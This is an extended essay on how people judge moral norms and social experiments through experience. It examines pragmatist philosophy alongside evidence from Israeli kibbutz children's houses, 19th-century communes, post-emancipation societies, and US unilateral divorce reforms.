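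This reply covers many moral judgments, but it doesn't seem to cover all of them. People learn from experience what torture does to its victims, but it is harder to believe that experience could have shown that torturing someone for fun was fine. If no result could count against a judgment, it isn't serving as a hypothesis, whatever its origins. The critic appears to be right about a small number of judgments like this one, and a pragmatist can concede that they aren't hypotheses without losing much.

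Kitcher's favourite example also supports the critic. John Woolman, an 18th-century American Quaker, was asked by his employer to write out a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He did it, but wrote in his journal that he was "afflicted in his mind". Over the following weeks and months he thought about it, talked to other Quakers and argued with defenders of slavery, and eventually became a determined opponent of slavery. As Kitcher tells it, the progress came through conversation, and Woolman ran no trial of a society without slaves.

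However, the same story shows why a strong feeling is not enough. Woolman knew that other people did similar work every day and felt untroubled. Some respected figures, including the minister Cotton Mather, thought that acquiring slaves was a duty. Woolman could not tell from his unease alone that his feeling was more reliable than theirs. Kitcher argues that a formal test, such as asking whether everyone could act on the same principle, would not have helped much either, because the dispute was largely about which exceptions were legitimate. But this claim is about how people reach and defend their convictions, and it leaves open whether there was a sound argument against slavery that Woolman could have used.

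In practice, Kitcher's method relies more on conversation than on experiment. He turns to new experiments in living when people can't agree, especially about unsettled facts. A group that favours one answer may then live by it, provided its members do so willingly and others accept that the question is open. He adds that not all such experiments are permissible. Sager (2014), in *Normative Ethics after Pragmatic Naturalism*, thinks that this normative stance doesn't fit the rest of Kitcher's theory, and that a pragmatist's ethics should be more experimental and closer to actual practice.

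Others have doubted how much conversation achieved. One of the commentators in *Moral Progress* describes much of the history of moral progress as a history of power, in which the oppressed eventually seized some. Kellogg thinks both accounts neglect how habits and beliefs shift during a long conflict. In 1872 Virginia Minor tried to register to vote in St. Louis, and when officials refused, she took her case to the Supreme Court and lost. Opponents of women's suffrage went on saying that women were too delicate to vote. Towards the end of the First World War, women entered the American workforce in large numbers, which undercut the claim that they were too fragile or mentally unfit. A constitutional amendment then gave them the vote in 1920.

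The war tested a forecast about what women could do, and the result was visible within a few years. The principle that women deserved an equal say did not depend on the war. William MacAskill, a philosopher known for his work on the long-term future, thinks reasoning matters more when society is changing fast. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Will MacAskill*, he rejects Burke's approach, arguing that copying other people works well only when conditions stay much the same, and recommends that people now work things out from first principles. That may well be the best they can do before there is evidence, though a pragmatist would add that their conclusions are still partly forecasts.

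The objection therefore narrows the argument about speed. When the main reason for a norm is that it stops a harm the victims can already describe, people are justified in adopting it immediately. They still need experience to learn about side effects, such as the suspensions that may have replaced the paddle, and about burdens they accept at first but may later resent. If nobody has ever lived in the new situation, there is no testimony to collect. Most proposals for new ways of life involve some mixture of these considerations.

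### Judges whom the norm has brought up

Suppose a society adopts a new way of bringing up children, waits fifty years, and then asks the adults who were raised that way what they think of it. Most approve. They may know from experience that it was good, or it may simply have produced people who would approve of it.

MacAskill illustrates this worry with the Nazis. If they had won the war, he says, their heirs would now be thinking, "I'm so glad that moral progress happened the way it did." Their approval would have been no evidence that the Nazis were right. His interviewer adds that people in general will be biased towards the values they grew up with. MacAskill still thinks that the abolition of slavery, feminism and democracy were real gains that history might have missed, and that good arguments influence what people believe, though only weakly.

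The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a related problem for individuals in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Her main real example is having a child. In her imaginary example, your friends have all become vampires and tell you it is wonderful, but they now judge it with vampires' preferences. You can't know beforehand what it would be like for you, and afterwards you would have a vampire's preferences too. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice may have to decide whether they want to discover what they would become. A child raised under a new norm from birth never faces this choice and has no earlier self to compare with.

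People can also come to want only what is available to them. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences, and Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers reported being ill or in indifferent health, while hardly any of the widows did, although the widows were generally more deprived. A survey of satisfaction would have missed the widows' deprivation.

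Dewey can't reply that judges should stay unchanged, since he thought that good inquiry changes what people value. In his theory, a person who learns from a norm and a person merely moulded by it both end up liking it, but he did distinguish the two. Someone with educated taste likes a thing for reasons she can state, and has enough experience to be confident that no further fact about it would put her off. Approval fails this test if it would disappear as soon as people learned about the norm's victims or met someone who lived differently. Kitcher similarly distinguishes the authority people feel a code has from the authority it has because adopting it would be progress. A good programme of socialisation can produce the feeling of authority for almost any code. In *Afterthoughts* he admits that the ethical project can "warp" the people it socialises.

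A small calculation shows how much the problem matters. Suppose a generation raised under a good norm has a 95% chance of approving of it, and that upbringing is so effective that a bad norm has an 85% chance. An observer who starts out thinking that the norm is equally likely to be good or bad should respond to approval as follows:

probability that the norm is good = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%

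After fifty years, the observer's estimate of the probability that the norm is good has risen by only three percentage points. If the generation rejects the norm, the chance that it is bad rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05), or 75%. These figures are invented, but rejection is stronger evidence than approval whenever upbringing makes people likely to approve of a norm whether it is good or bad. This also shows why education matters so much in Dewey's theory. He wanted schools to teach children to question what they had been taught. If such schooling cut a bad norm's chance of approval from 85% to 40%, approval would raise the probability that the norm was good to about 70%.

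Some evidence, such as deaths from cirrhosis or the illnesses recorded in the registers used in long follow-up studies, doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the policy. Such measurements would have served Sen's widows better than asking them how they felt. They also include people who can no longer give an opinion, which matters for MacAskill's example. The heirs of a Nazi victory would have been unanimous partly because the Nazis had murdered those who would have objected, so an inquiry into the consequences for everyone would have to include the people who were killed.

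But health can't settle the whole question. Americans gave up Prohibition even though fewer of them were dying of cirrhosis, and it would be odd to say they had misread the result. People can live long, healthy lives in a society that gives them no say in how they live. Someone also has to decide which outcomes to record, and a new norm may influence that choice.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill argued that the better of two pleasures is the one that almost everyone who has experienced both prefers. Applied to norms, this suggests asking migrants, converts and people who have left a community which norms they prefer. Elster's book contains a check on their answers. If someone comes to prefer the country after moving there, then prefers the city again as soon as she moves back, she is probably just getting used to each place. A preference that survives the return is more likely to be learned.

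Mill saw a weakness in his own test. He wrote that the capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant, easily killed", and people who have lost it may no longer be able to judge what they once enjoyed. People who move between ways of life are also an unusual group, since they often move because they were unhappy with the first. Comparing upbringings has a further limit that no sample can remove, because a person can live under two governments or in two marriages but has only one childhood. The nearest thing to Mill's judge is a parent who raises her children differently from how she was raised, but she experienced one upbringing as a child and the other as a parent.

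The new norm has not influenced outsiders, but they were brought up under norms of their own. If two societies each prefer their own way of life, an observer learns little from their preferences. An observer learns more when members of one society come to think that the other does something better, because that judgment goes against their upbringing. But if the Nazis had conquered the whole world, there would have been no outsiders left to ask.

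Dissent from people who grew up under the norm is perhaps the best evidence because, as in the calculation, their upbringing made dissent less likely. A few rebels prove little, because every way of life has them, but widespread rejection by the people who were meant to show that a way of life works is hard to explain away. Silence is harder to interpret. People may keep quiet because they are content or afraid, or because they have accepted a low opinion of what they deserve. In *Moral Progress*, Kitcher therefore calls for societies to review periodically, even where nobody has complained, whether they have good reason to discourage some groups from certain ambitions.

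It also helps to watch what people do. In a passage McDonald quotes, Dewey wrote that the care a person takes over the means to an end is the measure of how much he values it, whatever he says about it. Adults who praise their upbringing to an interviewer give weaker evidence than adults who go to some trouble to repeat it, or to avoid repeating it, with their own children. Some parents who had grown up in the communal children's houses of Israeli kibbutzim went to some trouble to raise their own children differently.

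## Small communities that tried new ways of life

The kibbutz parents who rejected the children's houses belonged to communities that had lasted long enough for children raised there to have families of their own. Few experimental communities last that long. Robert Owen, an industrialist and early socialist, ran two of the best-known ones of the 19th century, but neither produced much usable evidence about how children turn out when they are raised in a new way.

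Owen took over the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland in 1800. He gave the workers better housing and schooling, and he delayed child labour because he thought educated children would become more productive adults with longer working lives. The mills were very profitable. Owen judged the experiment himself, writing in *A New View of Society* (1813–16) that "multiplied experiments" over more than 20 years had proved his principles. As Schliesser points out, he shared neither his protocols nor his data. He compared himself only with the previous owner, his father-in-law, whose efforts he called "very partial". By 1816, when the oldest children born in the village under his management were about 16, he was already describing his principles as universal and proposing to apply them to the whole nation from above.

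Owen later turned to smaller communities that people joined voluntarily. The most famous, New Harmony in Indiana, opened in 1825 and had broken up by 1827. Its failure is evidence about whether a large group of strangers can quickly learn to share property and work, but it provides almost no evidence about the effects of upbringing, since a baby who arrived on the first day was about two when the community ended.

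### How long communes last

New Harmony's short life was not unusual. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected records on 83 American communes of the 19th century to learn whether rituals and taboos help keep members from leaving the work to others, which makes a commune fail if too many do it. They found that religious communes lasted longer when they demanded more of their members, but secular ones did not. In an earlier study of 200 communes, Sosis had found that 39% of the religious ones but only 6% of the secular ones survived for 20 years.

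Twenty years is just long enough to see one group of babies grow up. Seeing how they treat their own children takes at least another 10, and seeing them in old age takes 60 more. The great majority of secular communes therefore ended before anyone inside them could have judged their way of raising children. The religious communes that survived combined their way of raising children with a faith and a strict way of life, so it is hard to tell which of these affected the children.

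Religion may matter less than these figures suggest. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, studied 454 modern American communes and took several factors into account at once, whereas most earlier work had compared religious and secular communes directly. They found no significant direct effect of religion on survival, but a commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land did make a difference. Whether or not religion matters, the communes that last long enough to show the slower effects of an upbringing are not typical.

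After a commune closes, researchers can still learn from it by tracing the children, but by then the people who could have used the results to change the practice have dispersed. The kibbutzim are the exception, because they lasted and kept changing, and psychologists studied them for decades. Hillig (2003) reports that experts consider their communal education the "most comprehensively explored educational system worldwide".

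### The children's houses

Young Jewish socialists from Eastern Europe founded the first kibbutzim in Palestine in the early 20th century. A kibbutz is a cooperative community, typically of 400 to 900 people, whose members work for a common economy and receive what they need from it. *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) traces how these communities raised children over 70 years and reviews more than four decades of research on the results. The kibbutzim's most unusual practice was to have children sleep in a separate children's house from infancy, an arrangement that took shape in the 1920s and 1930s. None of the 183 other societies in a worldwide sample had infants sleep away from their parents.

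Some of the reasons for the children's houses were practical. The early kibbutzim were poor and in dangerous places, and the children lived in the only brick building while the adults slept in tents. The founders also wanted to free women for other work, make fathers less authoritarian, and raise people who would put the group first. Kibbutz educators drew on the psychoanalytic theory that conflicts between parents and children could cause lasting harm, and concluded that children would benefit from some distance from their parents. Someone who consulted leading psychologists in 1930, instead of waiting for results, might well have favoured the children's houses.

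Before the 1940s, two or three caregivers on a kibbutz looked after a group of 12 to 18 infants, fed them on a fixed schedule and restricted their parents' visits. After the Second World War, John Bowlby's work on children separated from their mothers replaced the older theories, and the kibbutzim gave mothers longer leave and put infants in smaller groups. From the early 1960s, mothers also visited during the day, in what members jokingly called the "love hour".

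Nighttime care changed less. Parents spent the late afternoon and evening with their children, put them to bed in the children's house and went home. Two watchwomen then looked after every child in the kibbutz under 12, making rounds and listening through intercoms. A different pair took over each week, so a baby who woke crying often met someone she hardly knew. Ofrit Shapira Berman, a psychoanalyst who grew up on a kibbutz, remembers beautiful days full of nature and creativity, and nights that were "almost pure terror".

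### What researchers measured

The first outsiders to write about kibbutz children relied mostly on their own impressions. The psychologist Bruno Bettelheim thought the children grew into capable adults with a certain "emotional flatness". Many of these early reports used small samples and no comparison group. In the 1950s Albert Rabin compared kibbutz children more systematically with children from a moshav, a semi-communal village where children lived with their families. Kibbutz infants lagged behind in social and verbal development, but the gap had disappeared by age ten. Another researcher tested a larger sample and found no lag even in infancy.

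The clearest evidence about communal sleeping came much later. In *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994) studied 48 infants aged 14 to 22 months. All of them spent their days in an infants' house, and 23 also slept there, while the other 25 slept at home. The researchers used the Strange Situation, a standard procedure in which a mother leaves her infant twice for three minutes and observers watch how the infant responds when she returns. Infants count as securely attached if their mother's return calms them, while those who both cling to her and push her away count as insecure. Three of the researchers rated the videotapes without knowing where each child slept.

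Sagi and colleagues rated 80% of the infants who slept at home as securely attached, compared with 48% of those who slept communally. The groups were similar in temperament, the quality of their daytime care and how their mothers played with them. The researchers concluded that the sleeping arrangements caused the difference. A mother who was attentive all afternoon but absent whenever her child woke at night would seem unpredictable to the child, however sensitive she was.

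The sample was so small that the difference would not have been statistically significant if the raters had judged two more of the communal sleepers secure. However, a 1985 study had also found less security among communal sleepers, with 59% of 85 infants secure, compared with 75% of 36 infants in city day care. Sagi and colleagues (1997), in *Ecological Constraints for Intergenerational Transmission of Attachment*, then interviewed 45 mothers about their own childhood attachments. The mother's type of attachment matched her child's in 76% of families whose infants slept at home, but in only 40% of those whose infants slept communally. This suggests that communal sleeping made mothers less likely to pass on their own type of attachment.

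Families were not randomly assigned to sleeping arrangements, and until the mid-1980s the more firmly socialist kibbutzim were the ones that kept communal sleeping. Sagi and colleagues argue that this ideological difference mattered little by the time of their study. The communal kibbutzim in their sample all voted to have children sleep at home between eight months and two years after the study, and many had waited mainly because they couldn't yet afford larger family houses. But Aviezer and colleagues acknowledge that sleeping at home came with other changes, including more permissive child-rearing, and that nobody had measured the effects of these changes separately.

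In the same comparison, infants who slept at home were as secure as infants elsewhere in Israel, even though they spent about nine hours a day, six days a week, in group care. Kibbutzim had originally provided group care both day and night, and the founders had defended both with the same theories. People could tell that the problem was the night care, not the day care, only because some kibbutzim had stopped group care at night but kept it during the day.

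### From insecure infants to adults

It is less clear how much an insecure attachment in infancy mattered later. Researchers who saw many of the children from the 1985 study again at age five found that their attachment to their mothers did not predict how they behaved in kindergarten. However, children who had been secure with a caregiver were more independent and empathic. A later study of early adolescents found that communal sleepers who had been insecure with their mothers as infants were less emotionally mature than the others.

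Rabin and Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi interviewed the same children as adults, 20 years after the original study. The kibbutz and moshav groups were very similar in education, achievement and how they functioned as spouses, though there was some evidence that those from the kibbutz found it harder to form intimate friendships.

The largest study of adults appeared about 30 years after most kibbutzim had given up communal sleeping. Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran (2020), in *Effects of Kibbutz communal upbringing in adulthood*, gave questionnaires to 1,185 people aged 30 to 79, of whom 735 had slept in children's houses. Most of those 735 reported as much intimacy and emotional skill as people who had not grown up on a kibbutz. But among adults with low self-esteem and poor attachment, the kibbutz group scored lower on intimacy and emotional skill. The researchers suggest that communal upbringing did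 lasting harm to a vulnerable minority.

That interpretation is plausible but hard to confirm. The study measured self-esteem and attachment in adulthood, so the upbringing may have influenced who ended up in the vulnerable group, and comparing only vulnerable people from each upbringing could be misleading. The study also compares an entire kibbutz childhood with an entire childhood elsewhere, so it can't isolate the effect of the sleeping arrangements as the infant study could. For most people, the long-run effects seem to have been much smaller than a psychologist would have feared from the results in infancy.

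### Why the kibbutzim changed their minds

By the early 1990s, only 3 of about 260 kibbutzim still had children sleeping communally. The movement to bring children home gained momentum in the 1960s and 1970s, before anyone had used the Strange Situation to classify kibbutz infants, so the research can't have been the main cause. Sagi and Aviezer (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of Children's Communal Sleeping in Israeli Kibbutzim*, describe their findings as corroborating a social change that was happening independently.

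Women led that change, and Aviezer and colleagues report that later generations of mothers claimed a larger share of their children's care than the founders had. People who had grown up in the children's houses may have put an end to them after becoming parents. The dates fit this explanation, since children who slept there around 1930 were having children in the 1950s, when members began to voice doubts, and the next generation became parents as the movement grew. The Jewish Independent's *From Kibbutz to Perth* gives the account of one man, Nachshon Goltz, who grew up in a children's house. Only two or three of the 18 children in his year group still live on the kibbutz, and he says the others all left because they would not raise their children as their parents had raised them.

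But Goltz is explaining other people's choices as well as his own, and people had many reasons to leave a kibbutz. In the 1994 study of infants, only about a third of the mothers in each group were born on a kibbutz, so many of those who wanted their children at home were probably remembering their own childhoods in a family home. The kibbutzim had also grown richer and could build bigger houses, younger members were less committed to the founders' ideology, and many women had found the jobs open to them disappointing. Parents who had grown up in the system probably played an important part in ending it, but nobody seems to have counted how they voted.

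These women were also reacting to a failure the founders had not expected. Communal child-rearing was supposed to make the sexes equal, but men never took on caregiving, and child care remained women's main responsibility. Many women responded by devoting themselves more to motherhood, which drew attention further away from the campaign for equality. This problem emerged only after decades, and it concerned the adults as much as the children.

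Much of the evidence against communal sleeping, on the other hand, had been available almost from the start. Many parents could see that their children were frightened and hated being left at night. One researcher measured the sleep of children aged one to six before and after they moved home. Within a year, they slept as well as children who had always lived with their families, even though the houses were overcrowded. The practice still lasted for 60 or 70 years, mostly because communities took so long to act on what parents already knew. In the early days, a family that disliked it could only leave the kibbutz, which left fewer people there to object. Some parents who stayed quietly took their children home now and then, or kept going back to the children's house to check on them.

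Undoing the practice was also expensive. Kibbutzim that had built small houses for couples had to enlarge them for families, and many went heavily into debt to do so in the 1980s. The buildings made the norm harder to reverse, but a kibbutz could still reverse it by voting for the change and borrowing the money.

Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn (2002), in *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children*, argue that communal sleeping was "predestined to be discontinued" because it went against what most parents and children need. This is easier to say in hindsight. The founders' theory had predicted the opposite, and the practice lasted longer than several theories of child development. If the kibbutzim had stayed poor, or if leaving them had been harder, it might have lasted much longer.

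### Who is left to judge

People who lived in the children's houses disagree about them. The last kibbutz to give them up was Baram, near the Lebanese border. The South China Morning Post's *Kibbutz children go home to parents* reports that young mothers pressed for the change and that members approved it by 134 votes to 27. One mother said she wanted to be at her child's bedside when he cried at night. Soon afterwards Yacob Zohar, aged 67, told The Independent, "We did not fail. It was a wonderful way of educating children." He said Baram had changed only because it was the last one left. In a documentary covered by the broadcaster PRI (2013), a man said he had called his parents by their first names all his life and still could not say the word "mother".

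The most informative opinions may be those of parents who had opposed moving children out of the children's houses to sleep at home. According to Aviezer and colleagues, most of these parents were satisfied once the move had happened. They had tried both arrangements as parents and changed their minds. Some may simply have got used to the new arrangement, but few parents seem to have changed their minds in the other direction, in favour of the children's houses.

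Members' opinions of a voluntary community should be discounted somewhat, because they chose to join and the people it suited least have usually left. *Mental Health and Wellbeing in Cohousing Communities* reports that every parent in a community called Poplar Grove thought it was a good place to raise children. That gives like-minded parents a reason to try it, but doesn't show how parents who value their privacy would get on there. The kibbutz founders were young idealists who had chosen hardship, and existing members voted on whether to admit newcomers. Kibbutz children had not chosen to join, so their experiences are better evidence. But they had unusually committed parents and excellent day care, and a community without those advantages might get worse results from the same communal sleeping arrangements.

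The roughly 260 kibbutzim provide less evidence than 260 independent communities would, because they belonged to a few national movements that shared an ideology and guided their choices. *Attachment Goes to Court* points out that the infant study's result concerns nights with unfamiliar watchwomen, and doesn't show that spending a night with the other parent harms young children of separated parents.

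A small community can at least show that a way of life is possible. The kibbutzim showed that group care from infancy, at a high standard and for every child, can work for generations. But they did so inside a larger society that supplied new members and new ideas about children, and gave unhappy families somewhere to go. At 18, kibbutz children left their age group for the army and met people who had grown up in families. Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran consider the possibility that any emotional difficulties came from the social world of the kibbutz and faded when young people left it. If so, the outside world is part of the reason most of them turned out so well. If all of Israel had adopted the children's houses in the 1930s, kibbutz children would have had no such world to enter, and the 2020 study could not have compared them with 450 outsiders.

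## Reforms of whole societies, judged early and late

Researchers could compare the kibbutzim with the rest of Israel, but a national law applies to everyone in the country. Judging one requires a comparison with other countries or regions that made the same change at a different time or not at all. The abolition of slavery, divorce at the request of one spouse, and same-sex marriage all spread unevenly enough to allow such comparisons. People judged each reform within a few years and again decades later, and their verdicts depended on when they looked and what they measured.

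### Emancipation and the sugar harvest

In 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the British Empire. Drescher's *The Mighty Experiment* (2002) describes how politicians, colonial officials, pamphleteers and scholars who opposed slavery backed their moral case with scientific arguments. They hoped that social science would calm the debate and give both sides some common ground. Adam Smith had supplied one such argument in 1776, when he wrote that free labour is cheaper in the end than slave labour. Many people in Britain judged emancipation by sugar exports, which offered a simple test of Smith's prediction.

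After emancipation, Jamaica's sugar output fell to roughly half as much in the early 1840s as in the last decade of slavery, and planters took this as proof that freed people would not work without compulsion. In Barbados, output held up and later grew. Planters there owned nearly all the land, so freed people had little choice but to go on working for them, whereas many Jamaicans could move to the hills and grow their own food. High sugar output might therefore mean that free labour worked well, or that workers had few other ways to make a living.

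The earliest verdicts were also flawed because most of the workers were not yet legally free. *A New System of Restraint* (Booth, 2023) points out that the British government proclaimed the end of slavery before anyone had written the rules for life after it. Abolitionists, officials and free Jamaicans saw the Haitian Revolution as a bloody catastrophe and agreed that abolition should be orderly. The government's solution was "apprenticeship", which from August 1834 made most former slaves keep working for their old owners without pay for much of the week. It was due to last up to six years, so comparisons of slave and "free" labour made in 1836 were mostly between slavery and a milder form of it.

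The apprentices saw this more clearly than most observers. They testified about the punishments that magistrates and planters imposed, and many resisted the work. Their resistance helped end apprenticeship in 1838, two years early.

### What freed people thought freedom was

Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats the post-slavery societies of Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in free labour. Most white observers thought emancipation would show whether black people would work for wages, but the freed people wanted to know what kind of life a free person could have. Anderson argues that their resistance changed what the experiments were about.

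In Haiti, enslaved people won their freedom by revolt in the 1790s. Their leader Toussaint Louverture, himself a former slave, then used soldiers to keep them on the plantations because he needed export crops to pay for an army. The freed people wanted land of their own, and over the following decades small farms replaced most of the great estates. Haiti was a disaster judged by sugar exports, but it went further than either of the other two in how many people could work for themselves.

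American freed people also connected freedom with land. *The Wartime Genesis of Free Labor*, a documentary history, follows former slaves in the Union-occupied South during the Civil War. Some worked for the army or for wages on plantations, and a few farmed independently. They and the people around them had "different – and often conflicting" ideas of freedom. *The Meaning of Freedom*, a chapter from an American history textbook, quotes a convention of black Alabamians who said that their former owners' property "was nearly all earned by the sweat of our brows". On one Tennessee plantation, former slaves claimed to be joint heirs to the estate. Few freed people got the land they wanted. But many families refused to work in supervised gangs as they had under slavery, and landowners had to let them farm separate plots in return for a share of the crop.

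Anderson concludes that in all three countries freed people ended up with more freedom at work than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have given them. She also thinks the freed people's actions partly corrected racist beliefs about them. More generally, she claims that experiments in living are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected can help to design and interpret them. The use of sugar exports as a measure illustrates the danger of leaving people out, since most of the people who chose it did not cut the cane.

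Three countries are a small basis for a general claim, and they were not independent of one another. British officials planned Jamaican emancipation with Haiti in mind, and Americans on both sides argued about the results in Jamaica. Critics of Anderson's related work on abolition object that she draws something like a law of history from how slavery ended in one country, though it ended differently elsewhere. *The Quest for Free Labor* partly answers this objection by looking at more countries, but it includes no case where freed people had no influence on the terms of their work, so it can't show how much their influence achieved. It shows more convincingly that outsiders can judge a reform by the wrong measure and that the people living under it may be the first to notice.

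Anderson's account also helps explain why some people lived close to slavery and learned nothing from it. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which summarises one of her lectures, describes John Newton, who captained slave ships and later wrote "Amazing Grace". Though deeply religious, he had no scruples about the trade at the time, and looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

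The verdict on American emancipation would have changed several times. An observer in 1870 would have seen black men voting and holding office across the South. By the early 1900s Southern states had taken the vote away from most of them, and many sharecroppers were deep in debt to landowners. Federal law did not reliably protect black Southerners' right to vote until 1965, a century after slavery ended. The results at each of these dates were evidence about what else freedom required, such as land, credit and protection at the polls, but none could have shown that freeing the slaves was a mistake.

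### How uneven timing creates a comparison

American divorce law is better suited to measurement, because dozens of states made a similar change within a short time. Before the 1970s, a spouse in most states could block a divorce unless the other could prove a fault such as adultery or cruelty. In 1969, Governor Ronald Reagan of California signed a law allowing unilateral divorce, which lets one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. The law took effect in 1970. Stevenson and Wolfers, in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006), count 37 such reforms, including one in the District of Columbia, and call them "experiments".

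Economists call this pattern staggered adoption. It allows the same kind of comparison that Petrova and colleagues made between states with and without bans on corporal punishment in schools. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, make this comparison for the divorce laws. They align the states by years since reform and estimate a separate effect for each year after it.

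The different dates of the reforms help rule out other explanations. If inflation or a change in attitudes raised divorces across the country in 1974, it would have affected one state four years after its reform, another just after and a third before. An effect that reliably appears three years after each state's reform, whatever the calendar year, is harder to attribute to national events.

As with the school bans, the estimates are reliable only if the assumption of parallel trends holds. Abadie and colleagues note that the data would resemble a randomised trial if legislators had decided by tossing a coin, but the states that reformed already had more divorces. That difference alone does not bias the estimates, because the method compares changes instead of levels. The estimates would be misleading if states had reformed because their divorce rates were rising unusually fast. Researchers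 can look for this in the years before each reform, when divorce rates in the two groups of states moved closely together.

Even so, a state rarely changes one law at a time. California changed its rules on abortion and on dividing a couple's property at about the same time as its divorce law, so the estimates may include some effects of the other changes.

### Divorce rates that rose and then fell

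American divorces rose from about three per 1,000 people a year in the late 1960s to more than five by 1980, and the new laws were an obvious possible cause. Leora Friedberg's 1998 study of the state reforms attributed about 17% of the increase between 1968 and 1988 to them. Her main estimate was a single effect for all the years after a reform. *Did Unilateral Divorce Laws Raise Divorce Rates?* (Wolfers, 2006) allowed the effect to change over time and found that divorces jumped after a reform, but that most of the rise disappeared within a decade.

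Abadie and colleagues re-estimated the effect on divorce rates using data from 1958 to 1998. Averaged over all the years after reform, the effect was 0.22 fewer divorces per 1,000 people, which was not statistically different from zero. This average combined an early rise with a later fall. Stevenson and Wolfers found that suicides among women did not clearly fall until about seven years after a reform.

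| Years since the reform | Change in divorces per 1,000 people a year, from Abadie and colleagues | Change in female suicide rate, from Stevenson and Wolfers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | about +0.3 | −1.4% |
| 5–6 | about +0.3 | −2.0% |
| 9–10 | below zero | −8.5% |
| 15–16 | about −0.4 | −11.7% |

A legislator reviewing the California law in 1975 would have found more divorces and no clear benefit to women's lives. A review in 1985 would have found fewer divorces than there would have been without the law, and a substantial fall in suicide. Abadie and colleagues suggest that divorces rose at first because couples whom the old law had kept together were separating, after which the rate could settle at a lower level. People may also have chosen spouses more carefully, knowing that either partner could leave.

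Later changes to custody and child support may account for part of the long-run fall. *The Fragility of Estimated Effects of Unilateral Divorce Laws on Divorce Rates* raises a more serious doubt. It applied other statistical methods to Wolfers' question and found his results "extremely fragile". It concluded that the laws' effect on divorce rates remains unclear, and that estimates become less certain when researchers let effects vary over time. This makes it harder to learn from slow reforms, because a single average can miss the late effects, while estimating each year's effect separately leaves less evidence for each estimate.

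### Wives who could threaten to leave

The evidence on suicide is somewhat stronger. Stevenson and Wolfers used death records from 1964 to 1996, when about 54 in every million women killed themselves each year. Nineteen or more years after a reform, the female rate was about 16% lower than it would otherwise have been, or roughly nine fewer deaths per million women a year. The estimates for the years before reform were all close to zero, as they should be if the law caused the change. The fall was concentrated among women aged 25 to 65. Teenagers, who were seldom married, showed no effect. Stevenson and Wolfers found no clear effect on men. When they allowed each state its own long-run trend, the estimates for women were similar but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

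They also used two national surveys, from 1976 and 1985, that asked couples how they settled conflicts. In states that had adopted unilateral divorce by 1985, the share of wives whose husbands had been violent towards them in the past year fell by 1.7 percentage points. In the other states it rose by 2.5 points. The gap of about four points is large compared with the average rate of 11.7%. However, 31 states had already changed their laws by 1976, so the "before" survey mostly describes marriages already under the new rules.

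The number of women murdered by their partners also fell by about 10%, but Stevenson and Wolfers warn that the fall may have begun before the reforms. That would make the assumption of parallel trends hard to believe, so their homicide result deserves much less weight than their suicide result.

The laws increased divorce too little to explain a fall of about a third in domestic violence. Stevenson and Wolfers argue that the possibility of leaving also changed marriages that continued. An abused wife who previously had to prove the abuse in court to get a divorce could now credibly threaten to leave, which gave her husband a reason to stop. Counting only divorces would miss this benefit, because some of it went to women who never divorced.

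### The children, a generation later

The effects on children once they grew up took longer to measure and looked less favourable. Gruber's *Is Making Divorce Easier Bad for Children?* (2004) uses 40 years of census data to compare adults who grew up under laws allowing unilateral divorce with adults who did not. A 2001 National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version reports that those who grew up under such laws had less education and lower family incomes. They also married earlier, and their early marriages were more likely to end in separation. The harm increased with the number of years a child had lived under the law, up to about eight years, and then levelled off.

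Gruber thought that the extra divorces were too few to explain all of this. He suggested that the law also weakened the spouse who was more committed to the marriage. That spouse could no longer refuse a divorce, and so had less power to insist on, for example, spending money on the children's education. Stevenson and Wolfers use the same mechanism to explain why violence fell. Letting either spouse leave may protect a wife whose husband is abusive but weaken one whose husband is selfish, so the law may have helped some families and harmed others.

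Even these results were not final. The children who grew up under the reform married early and separated more often, so the long-run effect would depend partly on their own children, according to the NBER summary. By the time of that summary, California's law was about 30 years old, the first children to grow up under it were adults, and some states were already considering stricter divorce laws.

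### Separating the law from the divorce

Measuring how divorce affects children requires a different comparison from measuring how easy divorce laws affect them, although people often cite evidence that divorce harms children as evidence against such laws. Studies of divorce compare children whose parents divorced with similar children who had less experience of it or none, while a study of the law has to compare all the children who grew up under it with all those who did not, including the majority whose parents stayed together.

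Johnston, Jones and Pope (2025), in *Divorce, Family Arrangements, and Children's Adult Outcomes*, studied divorce itself. They linked tax and census records for more than 5 million American children born between 1988 and 1993, and compared siblings. If parents divorce when one child is 4 and the other is 12, the younger child spends eight more years of childhood in a divorced family, but both have the same parents. The researchers used such differences to estimate the effect of the extra years.

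Parental divorce before age six reduced children's later earnings by 9% at age 25 and 13% at 27. The loss grew as careers got under way, so a study that stopped at 25 would have understated it. Early divorce also raised the rate of teenage births by 73%, the chance of being in prison by 43% and the chance of dying by age 25 by 35%, though prison and early death remained rare. It had no significant effect on whether people in their mid-twenties were married or had a job. Household income halved when parents separated, and families tended to move to poorer neighbourhoods, often far from one parent. These changes accounted for 25% to 60% of the effects on children.

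A cause that appeared at the time of the divorce and then persisted, such as a parent's drinking, could produce some of the same results. Johnston and colleagues looked for signs of this and found little. But they say their work is not a direct assessment of divorce laws. They could not identify equally unhappy families that stayed together, and unhappy couples might have separated even if they could not legally divorce.

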